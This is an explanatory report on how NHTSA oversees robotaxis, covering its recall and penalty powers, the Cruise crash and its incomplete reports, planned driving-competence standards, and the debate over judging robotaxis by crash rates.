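Waymo filed all its robotaxi recalls without an order from NHTSA. If a company refuses to act, the agency can take increasingly strong steps, ending in federal court, though it seldom takes the later ones. NHTSA can also impose fines, but not for bad driving. In 2024 it fined the robotaxi company Cruise because its reports of a crash that badly injured a pedestrian left out the worst part.

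### The five-day deadline

A company must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). The statute, *Notification of defects and noncompliance* in the U.S. Code, is more lenient because the duty starts only when the manufacturer decides in good faith that a defect exists.

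The difference matters when a company takes a long time to decide. Waymo filed its flood report five working days after its Safety Board chose a recall, and its first closed-lane report four working days after the board chose that recall. But Waymo had begun reviewing the closed-lane incidents seven weeks before the board's decision, so NHTSA could ask whether it should have known sooner. ODI can investigate this through a timeliness query, but it does not appear to have opened one into Waymo.

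### From information requests to a recall order

The Transportation Department's inspector general audited ODI's investigations in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023). The average times in the table come from the audit's samples of cases from 2018, 2019 and 2021, and the yearly numbers are averages for 2018 to 2021. The times are too low because 15 of the 35 investigations were still open when the auditors counted the days.

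| Step | What triggers it | How long it takes | How often NHTSA uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory information request | NHTSA needs facts that the company holds | Waymo had 48 days to answer in the school bus case | Normally in every preliminary evaluation |
| Preliminary evaluation | Evidence of a possible defect | Target 120 days; average 617 in 2018–2019 and 296 in 2021 | About 17 a year |
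| Engineering analysis | Questions that need more data or testing | Target 365 days; average 1,001 in 2018–2019 and 307 for the only 2021 case | About 4 a year |
| Recall request letter | Enough evidence of a defect, but no recall | No fixed time | Rarely |
| Initial decision and public meeting | The company refuses the request | Months | Very rarely |
| Final decision and recall order | The company's arguments fail to persuade NHTSA | No deadline | Very rarely |
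| Federal lawsuit | The company refuses to obey | Often years | Very rarely |

Before opening an investigation, ODI scores the problem by how badly it could hurt someone and how often it happens. A hazard that could kill and gives little warning gets the highest rating even at the second-lowest of five frequency levels. NHTSA defines warning as something a typical driver or occupant would notice, a definition that doesn't fit a robotaxi endangering a patient several streets away. ODI applies the method unevenly, and the inspector general found no score in 41% of ODI's records.

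Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a defect, including a fire department that has repeatedly had to move robotaxis. The agency is supposed to answer within 120 days, but it took 695 days to deny one petition from 2018.

NHTSA's broadest power is to demand information. Section 30166 of the U.S. Code lets it subpoena witnesses and records and order any person to answer specific questions, under oath if necessary. A general order can cover a whole industry, as the Standing General Order on crash reports does, while a special order goes to a particular company or person. If the recipient refuses, NHTSA can go to court, and anyone who disobeys the judge's order can be punished for contempt.

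The same section defines a "motor vehicle accident" as an occurrence, associated with a vehicle's operation, that results in injury, death or property damage. The definition does not mention a collision, so it arguably covers a robotaxi delaying an ambulance if the patient dies as a result. It applies only to that section and does not settle whether such a delay can justify a recall, but it gives NHTSA a stronger basis for investigating the delay.

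Investigations are slow even when a company cooperates. ODI's school bus evaluation of Waymo stayed open for 385 days, more than three times the 120-day target, before the recall query replaced it. The evaluation of the Santa Monica collision passed the same target in May 2026 and still appears to be open. The recall query would have to finish by early March 2027 to meet its own 120-day target. If it takes 488 days, the average for queries in the 2018–2019 sample, it will finish in March 2028, and Waymo will probably have replaced the software several times by then.

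ODI staff gave the auditors several reasons for the delays, including heavy correspondence, extensions for manufacturers and the time needed to word petition denials tactfully. In one case, ODI finished the paperwork for an extension four months after the company's documents were originally due.

Most companies agree to a recall before NHTSA makes a formal finding. The agency calls this an "influenced recall", though the company may still describe it as voluntary. If a company doesn't agree, a panel of NHTSA experts may review the evidence before ODI sends a recall request letter, which the company can refuse.

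NHTSA next makes an initial decision that a defect exists. The agency must give the company the information behind the decision and publish a notice. According to the car-buying site Autobytel, the agency's head of enforcement makes this initial decision, and the administrator makes the final one after a public meeting. The statute lets any interested person present arguments, so fire chiefs and school officials could argue against a robotaxi company and passengers could speak in its favor.

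A company can resist a recall request for more than a year, as the airbag supplier ARC Automotive did. NHTSA asked ARC in April 2023 to recall tens of millions of inflators, and ARC refused. The agency issued an initial decision that September and held a public meeting in October. In the summer of 2024, fifteen months after its request, NHTSA had reached only a revised initial decision.

If a company defies a final order, the Justice Department can sue to enforce it, but NHTSA must prove its case again from the start. The lawsuit over GM's 1980 X-cars did not end until 1988. During such a case, NHTSA can order the company to tell owners that the government considers their vehicles defective, under the U.S. Code section *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*. This notice protects ordinary car owners while they wait, but Waymo owns its robotaxis, so the notice would go to Waymo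 itself.

### Ordering a better remedy

A company can also file a recall and then fail to fix the problem. Section 30120 of the U.S. Code allows NHTSA to hold a hearing, on its own initiative or in response to a petition, on whether the remedy is adequate. If it is not, the agency must order the company to take specified action.

NHTSA used this approach in July 2015, when it held a public hearing on 23 Fiat Chrysler recalls. Later that month the company accepted a $105 million civil penalty and agreed to buy back some vehicles. The power fits the school bus case well, because NHTSA could issue an order without a new defect finding if Waymo's update had failed to correct the fault Waymo reported. An order would be harder to justify for incidents with a different cause.

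### Civil penalties

The maximum fine for most violations of the vehicle safety law is $27,874 each, with a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series, according to *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Agencies normally raise their penalties every year for inflation, but the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without the price data for October 2025, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

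Each vehicle counts as a separate recall violation. If a company refused to fix a defect in 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's latest closed-lane recall, it could owe about $125 million. The fine for not answering an information request grows daily. One unanswered question would cost up to $10 million a year and take nearly 14 years to reach the cap. A company as rich as Alphabet could easily afford that, so a court order would be the more serious threat.

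If NHTSA's inquiry finds that Tesla wrongly certified 1,000 Cybercabs, the maximum fine would be about $28 million. That may be the largest fine now in prospect for a robotaxi company, and it would be for certification rather than how the cars drive. In *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*, Bode (2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, as saying the inquiry probably showed that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla".

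NHTSA often settles penalty cases through a consent order. The company agrees to pay and to meet certain conditions, and the agency agrees not to seek further penalties for the violations covered. This avoids a lawsuit and lets NHTSA obtain changes that a fine alone would not bring.

### What NHTSA cannot do

NHTSA cannot revoke Waymo's licence because it never issued one. It has more direct control over Zoox because it can change the conditions of the company's exemption.

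The agency also has no quick way to halt a fleet. It can ask a judge for an injunction, but it needs evidence strong enough to persuade the court. Without an injunction, the most it can do to a car on the road is impound it for up to 72 hours after an accident, and it must compensate the owner for any loss of use. California, by contrast, did not have to go to court before it banned Waymo from the state's freeways.

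No federal fine exists for blocking a fire engine. NHTSA can punish violations such as selling vehicles that fail a standard, neglecting a recall and withholding information, but not conduct in traffic. It could order companies to report every blockage and then fine a company that hid one. So far, the agency has chosen not to extend its reporting rules this way.

### Fewer staff

NHTSA has lost nearly a third of its employees since 2024. It had 790 at that year's peak and 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), and USAFacts puts the number at about 545 in May. Much of the drop came from financial incentives to leave, Automotive World's Burnett reported in 2025. Morrison, then awaiting confirmation, insisted that NHTSA would lose no oversight capacity.

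After an early round of staff cuts in February 2025, a spokesman told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that NHTSA had kept the positions critical to its mission and was still considerably larger than four years earlier. By May 2026, the agency was about 8% smaller than in 2012. An organisation chart from NHTSA (2026) showed that in February 2026 it had a permanent head of enforcement, but the top rulemaking job and the post of deputy chief counsel were vacant.

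NHTSA does not appear to publish how many people investigate automated driving. The latest detailed count for ODI is from 2021, when its main investigative and supporting divisions had 88 full-time staff, up from 54 in 2016. The inspector general noted that the number of investigations barely changed despite this growth, so staffing is not the only constraint. But robotaxi cases can take an unusual amount of work because staff have to study all the video and software records that ODI requests.

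### The Cruise crash

Cruise was Waymo's main rival until late 2023. On the night of October 2 that year, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. She survived with serious injuries.

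Cruise later explained in its recall report that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape because it clears the road, but here a person was under the car, and the maneuver dragged them. A human driver caused the first impact, and the Cruise car may have been unable to avoid the second, but the Cruise car alone caused the dragging.

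### What Cruise told the regulators

On October 3, Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the whole event. Later that day it filed the written report that the Standing General Order then required within one day. Neither the narrative in that report nor the October 11 follow-up report mentioned that the car had moved again after its first stop. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on November 3.

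NHTSA therefore had evidence of the dragging from the first day, but the offence was more than technical because people outside the agency rely on the written reports. For example, the insurance institute's researchers had to rely mainly on companies' written accounts to judge how serious robotaxi crashes were.

California's regulators had a stronger complaint. The video they first saw ended when the car stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. Cruise insisted at the time that it had shown them the full recording. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and then had to ask Cruise for the rest of the footage.

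### How the regulators responded

| Date | Action | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-October 2023 | NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians | Driving |
| October 24, 2023 | California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Driving and misleading information |
| October 26, 2023 | Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide | The suspension and loss of public trust |
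| November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 cars | The dragging |
| June 2024 | California's Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty | Withheld information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA and Cruise signed a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine | A false report |
| December 2024 | GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis | Cost and competition |

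NHTSA was the first to open a formal investigation, but California was the first to take cars off the road, 22 days after the crash. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Because it gave both reasons, it is unclear whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise's permits over the crash alone. The suspension left Cruise able to apply to get the permits back. Newsday incorrectly reports that they were revoked.

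The recall was the consequence that most clearly resulted from how Cruise's cars drove. It updated the software in all 950 cars in the fleet, but by then California had barred them from driving without a person at the wheel, and Cruise had stopped running them driverless elsewhere.

### The consent order

NHTSA signed the order on September 26, 2024, almost a year after the crash. The order does not show how the two sides arrived at the $1.5 million penalty. The first report went uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23. If each day counted separately for each report, the current daily maximum would give $1.5 million. The penalty was small for a company of GM's size, but it may have been close to the most NHTSA could have obtained for those two reports. Cruise had also corrected four reports on other, low-speed crashes.

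The reporting terms were more demanding than the fine. Cruise had to submit a plan for improving its crash reports within 60 days. Every 90 days it also had to tell NHTSA:

- how many cars it had operated and how many miles they had driven in each postal code
- which software updates could affect the driving
- what traffic violations its cars had committed, including those that drew no citation
- which safety benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its service.

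NHTSA does not routinely require any robotaxi company to report its mileage or traffic violations, so the order would have given the agency much better information about Cruise than it has about Waymo. NHTSA could demand the reports every 60 days, and GM representatives had to attend quarterly meetings. The order ran for two years, with an option for a third, and left the agency's investigation of Cruise's driving open.

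But NHTSA obtained these terms only because Cruise had broken a reporting rule. The agency could not obtain them on the same grounds from a company that reports its crashes accurately, however often that company's cars block the road.

### The criminal case and the end of the robotaxis

Federal prosecutors criminally charged Cruise for the omission in its report to NHTSA, not for the crash itself. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors would drop the charge if the company cooperated and met the agreement's conditions for three years.

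GM announced on December 10, 2024, that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and use the technology for driver assistance in its own cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines, which totaled about $2.1 million, cannot have driven the decision. The suspension did far more damage, because Cruise earned nothing from driverless rides for more than a year while Waymo kept expanding. GM might have stopped funding the robotaxis anyway, but Cruise's incomplete account had made it much harder to persuade California to let the cars return.

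## Writing driving competence into federal standards

Recalls correct faults after they appear on the road, but NHTSA also wants to specify in advance what a driverless car must be able to do. On March 10, 2026, the agency announced that it would start writing performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to turn into one or more federal safety standards. Developers would then have to certify that their software's driving meets those standards, as they now do for brakes and lamps.

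In his July interview with Bloomberg, carried by Claims Journal, Morrison said NHTSA would first ask the public and the industry for comments. It would then identify "behavioral competencies", each with a test. These are driving tasks that a developer must show its vehicle can perform, such as yielding to an ambulance. Morrison aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Progress since March

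NHTSA is still early in the process. The federal rulemaking agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, lists the project at the "prerule" stage, with an advance notice due in October 2026. NHTSA would use that notice only to ask questions, and would then have to propose a rule, consider comments on it, issue a final version and give companies time to comply. The agency was still drafting the notice in early September, according to Fischer, and does not appear to have published it by early December.

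NHTSA asked similar questions in an advance notice in December 2020. It sought views on fitting automated driving into its standards and on changing how it writes them so that they could keep up with the technology, but no competency standard followed.

The law firm Sidley doubts that this attempt will be finished in time and notes that even a proposed rule is far off (*The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the standards (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). If the consortium runs its full three years, it will end in mid-2029, after Trump has left office, though it may produce useful results sooner.

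NHTSA has not committed to testing cars at emergency scenes. The agenda entry names only two subjects for the tests, how the operator intends to run the system and where the system would be the sole driver, but the phrase "among other things" leaves room for more. It would be surprising if NHTSA left emergencies out, because Morrison's letter described them as foreseeable without using the word. The emergency response bill in Congress would settle the question by requiring a standard on the subject within two years.

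### Guidance in the meantime

NHTSA plans to cover emergency crews in its updated guidance, which will replace *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*, from 2017. Fischer expects it to cover wireless software updates too. The guidance will be voluntary, but NHTSA won't have to reduce its advice to a test, as it would for a standard. It could recommend, for example, that an operator plan its remote staffing for a citywide power cut.

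The industry already has voluntary advice of this kind. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for First Responder Interactions* (2024) classifies encounters with emergency crews as direct, indirect or informational, and recommends that each company draw up an interaction plan. It came out 20 months before the San Francisco outage. The outage is a reason not to expect too much from more voluntary advice, though it doesn't prove the existing advice was bad, because nobody has published how closely Waymo followed it.

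### What the law demands of a standard

Under section 30111 of the U.S. Code, a federal safety standard must serve "motor vehicle safety", be practicable and use objective terms. Morrison told Bloomberg that the last requirement means a manufacturer must be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. American manufacturers need that certainty because they certify their own vehicles, and a company cannot honestly certify that its car drives "appropriately" if the answer depends on an official's later opinion.

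Courts have enforced the requirement that federal safety standards be objective. In 1972, in a case Chrysler brought, a federal appeals court sent part of an airbag rule back to NHTSA because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough. The court wanted a test that would give the same result under identical conditions, based on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. Achieving this took NHTSA some effort even for a dummy, which responds the same way each time, so a repeatable test of driving competence would probably be harder to write.

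A developer could also challenge a standard under the first requirement. "Motor vehicle safety" has the same definition for standards as for recalls, so the developer could again argue that delaying an ambulance is not a traffic accident, and that a standard aimed only at delay falls outside the law. NHTSA could defend the standard more easily if it tied the test to the risk of a collision with the ambulance or its crew.

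### A test of yielding to an ambulance

Yielding to a moving ambulance is probably the easiest emergency competency to test. NHTSA has published no such test, so the settings below are invented.

| Feature | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| Lights | Red and white, 75 flashes a minute, in daylight |
| Siren | Rising and falling tone, 120 decibels at 10 feet |
| Ambulance's speed | A constant 50 mph |
| Robotaxi's speed | 30 mph at the start |
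| Approach angle | From directly behind, starting 500 feet back |
| Lane layout | Straight road, two lanes each way, robotaxi in the left lane |
| Other traffic | None |
| Pass criterion | The robotaxi leaves the left lane before the gap falls to 150 feet, then stops at the right-hand kerb until the ambulance has passed, without touching anything |

The ambulance gains on the robotaxi at 20 mph, or about 29 feet per second. The robotaxi fails if the gap shrinks by 350 feet, so its software has about 12 seconds to detect the ambulance, choose a response and change lanes. It has less time if the car brakes while still in the left lane. Satellite positioning and video can measure the speeds, the gap and the lane change, so the test should count as objective.

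Passing a test once would prove little, because the software may fail the next time. Ten consecutive passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 consecutive passes, by the rule of three.

That is for a single set of conditions. If each of the first seven features had just three settings, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Running each one 300 times would take about 656,000 runs, or more than six years of continuous testing at five minutes a run. Developers would have to do most of it in simulation, and NHTSA would then need an objective way to show that the simulator was accurate. In practice, NHTSA would pick a few combinations, and which ones it picked would matter a great deal.

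Developers could also tune their software to the published test. NHTSA can reduce this by setting a range, such as any ambulance speed from 40 to 60 mph, and choosing the exact speed when it checks a car, but it can't do much about situations the test leaves out. The worst known blockages happened at or near scenes where crews were already working, or in streets full of other stopped cars. A robotaxi could pass every run above and still drive over a fire hose, ignore an officer's hand signal or wait in the only open lane for remote assistance.

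NHTSA could design tests for some of those failures. For example, it could put a robotaxi in a single open lane, bring an ambulance up behind it, and time how long the car takes to clear the way, including any wait for a remote assistant. But a test of one vehicle cannot reproduce a queue of requests from hundreds, so the assistant would presumably answer quickly.

The tests would also need to include a stopped school bus for which the car must stay still. Waymo's school bus fault came from software that moved out of a bus's way too readily, and training only for the ambulance test, which requires the car to move aside, might make that kind of error more likely.

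Software updates would also complicate certification. Federal standards generally apply to a vehicle when it is made and first sold, but Waymo regularly replaces the software in cars it already runs. A certificate from March would be weak evidence about software released in August, unless NHTSA found a way to make companies repeat the tests.

Engineers have already worked on alternatives to a handful of track tests. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies* (2021) links each competency to important scenarios in the places where a vehicle will operate, and treats the results as part of a larger safety argument. SAE's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) provides measurements that an outside evaluator could add up over many real journeys. NHTSA would learn far more from Waymo's reported 50,000 weekly encounters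 with emergency vehicles in California than it could from a test track. But these encounters happen only after a company's cars are on the road, and no two encounters are the same, so they suit monitoring better than certification.

### Safety cases and safety management systems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For emergency scenes, a developer might argue that its cars detect sirens reliably, that its no-go zones keep most cars away, and that it has enough remote staff to handle the remaining cases. An assessor could ask how many requests the staff can handle at once. Asking this might have exposed Waymo's weakness before the San Francisco outage, whereas an ambulance test would not have.

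A safety management system is how a company organises itself to find and control hazards. It covers who can stop a software release, how staff report problems, and whether anyone checks that a fix worked. Waymo's Safety Board and Field Safety Committee are the sort of bodies such a system would include. They also show its limits, since the committee reviewed the closed-lane incidents in April but Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes in November.

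Both approaches rely mainly on process. A safety case can include evidence about behaviour and crashes, but the regulator is judging how well the company has argued, and two competent assessors may disagree. Both are therefore hard to fit into an American safety standard. NHTSA does use them elsewhere. According to Sidley, it asks companies seeking exemptions for a safety case, details of their safety management and a description of the car's fallback behaviour when it gets into difficulty.

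The United States has also endorsed the approach abroad. On June 24, 2026, it joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft that NHTSA released for comment in January included a safety case, a safety management system, requirements for the manufacturer's testing, and monitoring after deployment. The vote doesn't change American law. The international agreement behind such regulations requires the government to consider adopting this one but allows it to decide against it. This is probably why NHTSA describes its own project so narrowly, as the first performance standards in the world that can meet the Safety Act's "strict objectivity requirements".

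### Congress and the states

Congress could avoid the problem of objectivity by writing these requirements into law. In a July 22 letter, Transportation Secretary Duffy asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory and to require national data-sharing, according to Fischer. He also asked for tailored standards for driverless vehicles, an end to the caps on exempted fleets, and the pilot programme with power to override state laws.

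He wanted all this in the renewal of the law that funds national transport programmes, which was due to expire on September 30. The House Transportation Committee's version, the BUILD America 250 Act, includes a framework for automated commercial vehicles, mainly trucks and buses. Robotaxis are covered separately by Representative Robert Latta's January draft, the US House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026). It would amend NHTSA's authority over vehicles with automated driving systems and add safety measures for them. None of these measures appears to have become law by early December. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also lists making no changes among the options for Congress.

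The states could lose power even if Congress passes no new law. Under section 30103 of the U.S. Code, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not keep a different standard for the same aspect. NHTSA has not yet said how broadly it would write the competencies. If it adopted a competency standard for construction zones, Waymo might argue that California could no longer demand stricter proof before letting the company's cars back on the freeways. California would reply that it was licensing a driver, which is the states' job. An automated system can reasonably be described either as part of the vehicle or as its driver.

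Federal officials have been inconsistent about how much they want to replace state rules. NHTSA said its research consortium would inform "a single national standard" and end the patchwork of state rules. But in the September strategy, the department promised to encourage consistency without overriding the states' rules of the road, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The agenda entry classes the competency project as deregulatory, which is an odd label for new tests unless they replace existing rules.

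### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader test. It requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. A vehicle must also be able to drive with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

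The standard of a "competent and careful driver" is higher than average human driving. British courts already use it to decide whether someone drove carelessly, and they can convict even when nobody has crashed. A car that stopped across an ambulance's path for no good reason would presumably fall short of that standard.

Britain's "careful and competent" standard would almost certainly fail the American requirement for objectivity. Britain can use it because ministers authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself, and can suspend the authorisation later, so the manufacturer doesn't have to judge its own car. But officials have discretion over where to draw the line, so developers cannot know exactly what will qualify. The approach is also largely untried. In 2025 the British government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

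| Approach | What the regulator looks at | What it mainly relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal competency test | Whether the car performs set manoeuvres | Behaviour |
| Safety case | The developer's argument and evidence | Process, with some evidence of behaviour and outcomes |
| Safety management system | How the company finds and controls hazards | Process |
| British test | Whether the car is as safe as a careful and competent driver, and whether roads become safer | Behaviour and outcomes |

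The British scheme and a safety case can address fleet-wide failures, which a competency test of one car will mostly miss. But only the competency test produces a clear result that an outsider can check without trusting the company or the regulator. Combining all three makes more sense than using any one alone, and the UN regulation already comes close to that.

### Removing rules written for human drivers

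While NHTSA works on the new standards, it is removing parts of the old ones. Sidley counted eight rulemakings that would change ten standards to suit automated vehicles. Most of the changes are small. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2026) proposes to stop requiring a gear-position display in cars without manual controls. These cars would also no longer need windscreen wipers or defrosters. NHTSA also plans to revisit sun visors, and it would let manufacturers put the tyre-pressure label on the left of a car that has no driver's side.

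The changes to the brake and mirror rules are the best argument that this is consistent. *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* (Chemello, 2026) reports that NHTSA would drop the brake pedal requirement but keep the stopping distances, with new test procedures for automated vehicles. For rear visibility, the agency plans to require the vehicle to detect the test cylinders that a driver now has to see in a mirror or on a screen. Morrison told Bloomberg that he wanted to keep the performance requirements and "get rid of the design-restricting elements". A competency standard follows the same principle, because it tests what a car does without prescribing its parts. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026) describes the Zoox exemption as part of the same shift toward demonstrated performance.

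NHTSA wants to exempt cars without manual controls from the windshield wiper standard because that standard exists to give a human driver a clear view. But cameras and other sensors also get wet, icy and dirty, and no federal standard requires a robotaxi to keep them clean. The exemption wouldn't remove any existing protection for sensors, but it would leave the equivalent requirement for an automated driver to a competency standard that may be years away.

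Removing pedals and steering wheels also makes it harder for emergency crews to move a stuck robotaxi, which was one of Morrison's complaints. NHTSA mentions no other way for a firefighter to move one in the summary of its brake proposal.

Timing is the more serious objection. The proposals to remove old requirements are specific, and several have been out for comment, while the competency project has not yet produced its first set of questions. NHTSA expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it has updated the old standards. Without exemption reviews, the agency would lose its one chance to ask about emergencies before a robotaxi carries paying passengers. If NHTSA removes the old requirements first, the next company with a car like Zoox's could self-certify its vehicle and start service without answering those questions, as Waymo did.

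## The argument over judging robotaxis by crash rates alone

The disagreement is over how much a good crash record should offset failures such as blocking ambulances, and whether it can ever excuse them. No researcher, doctor or company appears to have argued in print that a low crash rate is enough to show that a robotaxi is safe. If it were enough, NHTSA's planned competency tests would be pointless.

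### The case for relying on crash rates

Road crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues that Americans have come to accept such deaths as normal but judge robotaxi technology by each mistake it makes. The article calls the human driver "the control group". It considers how often a failure happens, how quickly the company fixes it, and how often people make the same mistake.

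Jonathan Slotkin, a surgeon, made the argument in The New York Times by analogy with medical trials. Researchers sometimes end a trial early because a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, Slotkin thinks Waymo's results are that clear, and he wants driverless cars to spread quickly.

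Others would accept a much smaller improvement. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) credits a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves with popularising the idea that companies should deploy driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Koopman and his co-author Widen, a law professor, reject that idea.

Even strong supporters of the technology want checks beyond crash rates. Skeptic's article calls for independent audits and first-responder protocols, and would restrict the cars wherever they do worse than human drivers. Waymo has recalled software that had injured nobody, but it also cites its crash record in reply to complaints about other matters. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* points out that when an Austin television station asked about another passed school bus, Waymo began its answer with its low rate of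 pedestrian injuries. Waymo also said its cars had improved around buses.

### Lives saved and the cost of waiting

The best argument for crash rates is that they count deaths and injuries, which matter more than most of the other trouble robotaxis cause. Insurance claims support Waymo's figures. *Skeptic* cites an analysis by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles than human drivers would have produced. But NAMIC, an association of mutual insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of claims before insurers set different rates for automated miles, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

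Slotkin's comparison with a medical trial is less convincing. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier pairs it with a reply from a forthcoming book: a drug company may not skip the rules on trials just because patients would otherwise die. Doctors also keep watching for side effects after they stop a trial early. And a trial tests one treatment, whereas Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' cars are. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis had a crash record several times worse than human drivers', but Tesla withholds its descriptions of the crashes as confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check the comparison.

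Restricting a fleet that is safer than human drivers would lead to more injury crashes, and Waymo's figures can be used to estimate how many. Per million miles, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would, including 0.2 fewer that kill or seriously injure someone. If Waymo parked a fleet that drove 10 million miles a month and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 31 more injury crashes a month, including about two that were serious or fatal.

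The school-hours pause that Austin's district requested would have led to far fewer extra crashes. Mileage totals from Fortune and Waymo imply that the company's cars drove about 1.6 million miles a month in Austin between October 2025 and June 2026. If an eighth of that driving fell within the requested hours, the pause would have led to about one extra injury crash every seven weeks and one extra serious crash every two years. These estimates are probably too high, because human drivers would not replace all the miles that robotaxis drive empty.

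The pause might have done more harm than good. Waymo's cars were illegally passing about five school buses a month, so the pause would have reduced serious injuries only if more than about one in 120 of those passings seriously hurt a child. The real risk is probably lower. Koopman suggested less disruptive measures, such as keeping the cars away from scheduled bus stops at pickup times, which would have protected the children while losing very few miles.

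### Vivid incidents and human mistakes

Skeptic's article also warns about the availability heuristic, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A robotaxi that hits a child makes the news, while most drunk drivers do not. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses* (2026) takes the school bus violations seriously but calls the coverage of the blocked ambulance in Austin "a little overblown", because the car soon moved and another ambulance had stopped just up the road.

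The warning is fair, but one robotaxi's mistake can reveal more than one human driver's, because thousands of cars may run the same software. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation over a single video, and Waymo then found a fault affecting 3,067 cars. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman suggests asking after each disruption whether the company could have foreseen it and has published a plan that others can check, which is better than asking whether the video was shocking.

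Human drivers also block ambulances and pass school buses, but there is little evidence on whether they do so more often than robotaxis. Koopman made a rough comparison for school buses in Austin. The school district had recorded 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars, while he estimated that it had caught about 1 in 100 human drivers.

However, a robotaxi drives for much of the day. If 200 cars had shared the 1.6 million miles a month, each would have driven about 8,000 miles, perhaps eight times as far as a typical private car. The fleet probably grew over those months, which would lower the mileage per car, but much of Koopman's twelvefold gap could disappear if he counted violations per mile.

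He also quotes a district police official as saying that about 98% of drivers who received a violation did not receive a second, and concludes that people are "more trainable" than Waymo's cars. That conclusion does not follow, because if only 1% of drivers get a violation in a semester, hardly any would get two even if nobody learned anything. Waymo has not published its own comparison, so neither side has shown whether people or Waymo's cars do better.

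### Failures and victims hidden by the average

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman describes a deliberately extreme thought experiment in which every car becomes driverless and annual US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. Few people would call those cars safe enough, even though 30,000 fewer people would die each year. Koopman calls such a pattern a "risk hot spot".

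The example shows that the total is not all that matters, but it is a much better argument for fixing the fault urgently than for going back to human drivers, who would kill 30,000 more people a year. Waymo's crash data also show little sign of a particular weakness. Skeptic cites an analysis of 56.7 million miles that found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 types of crash. That is reassuring about crashes, but the analysis would not detect a pattern of blocked ambulances.

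A lower total can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple the danger to pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 a year to more than 22,000, still well below today's total for all road deaths. People who could not afford the rides would bear more of the risk. So far, however, Waymo has recorded far fewer pedestrian injuries than expected from its benchmark.

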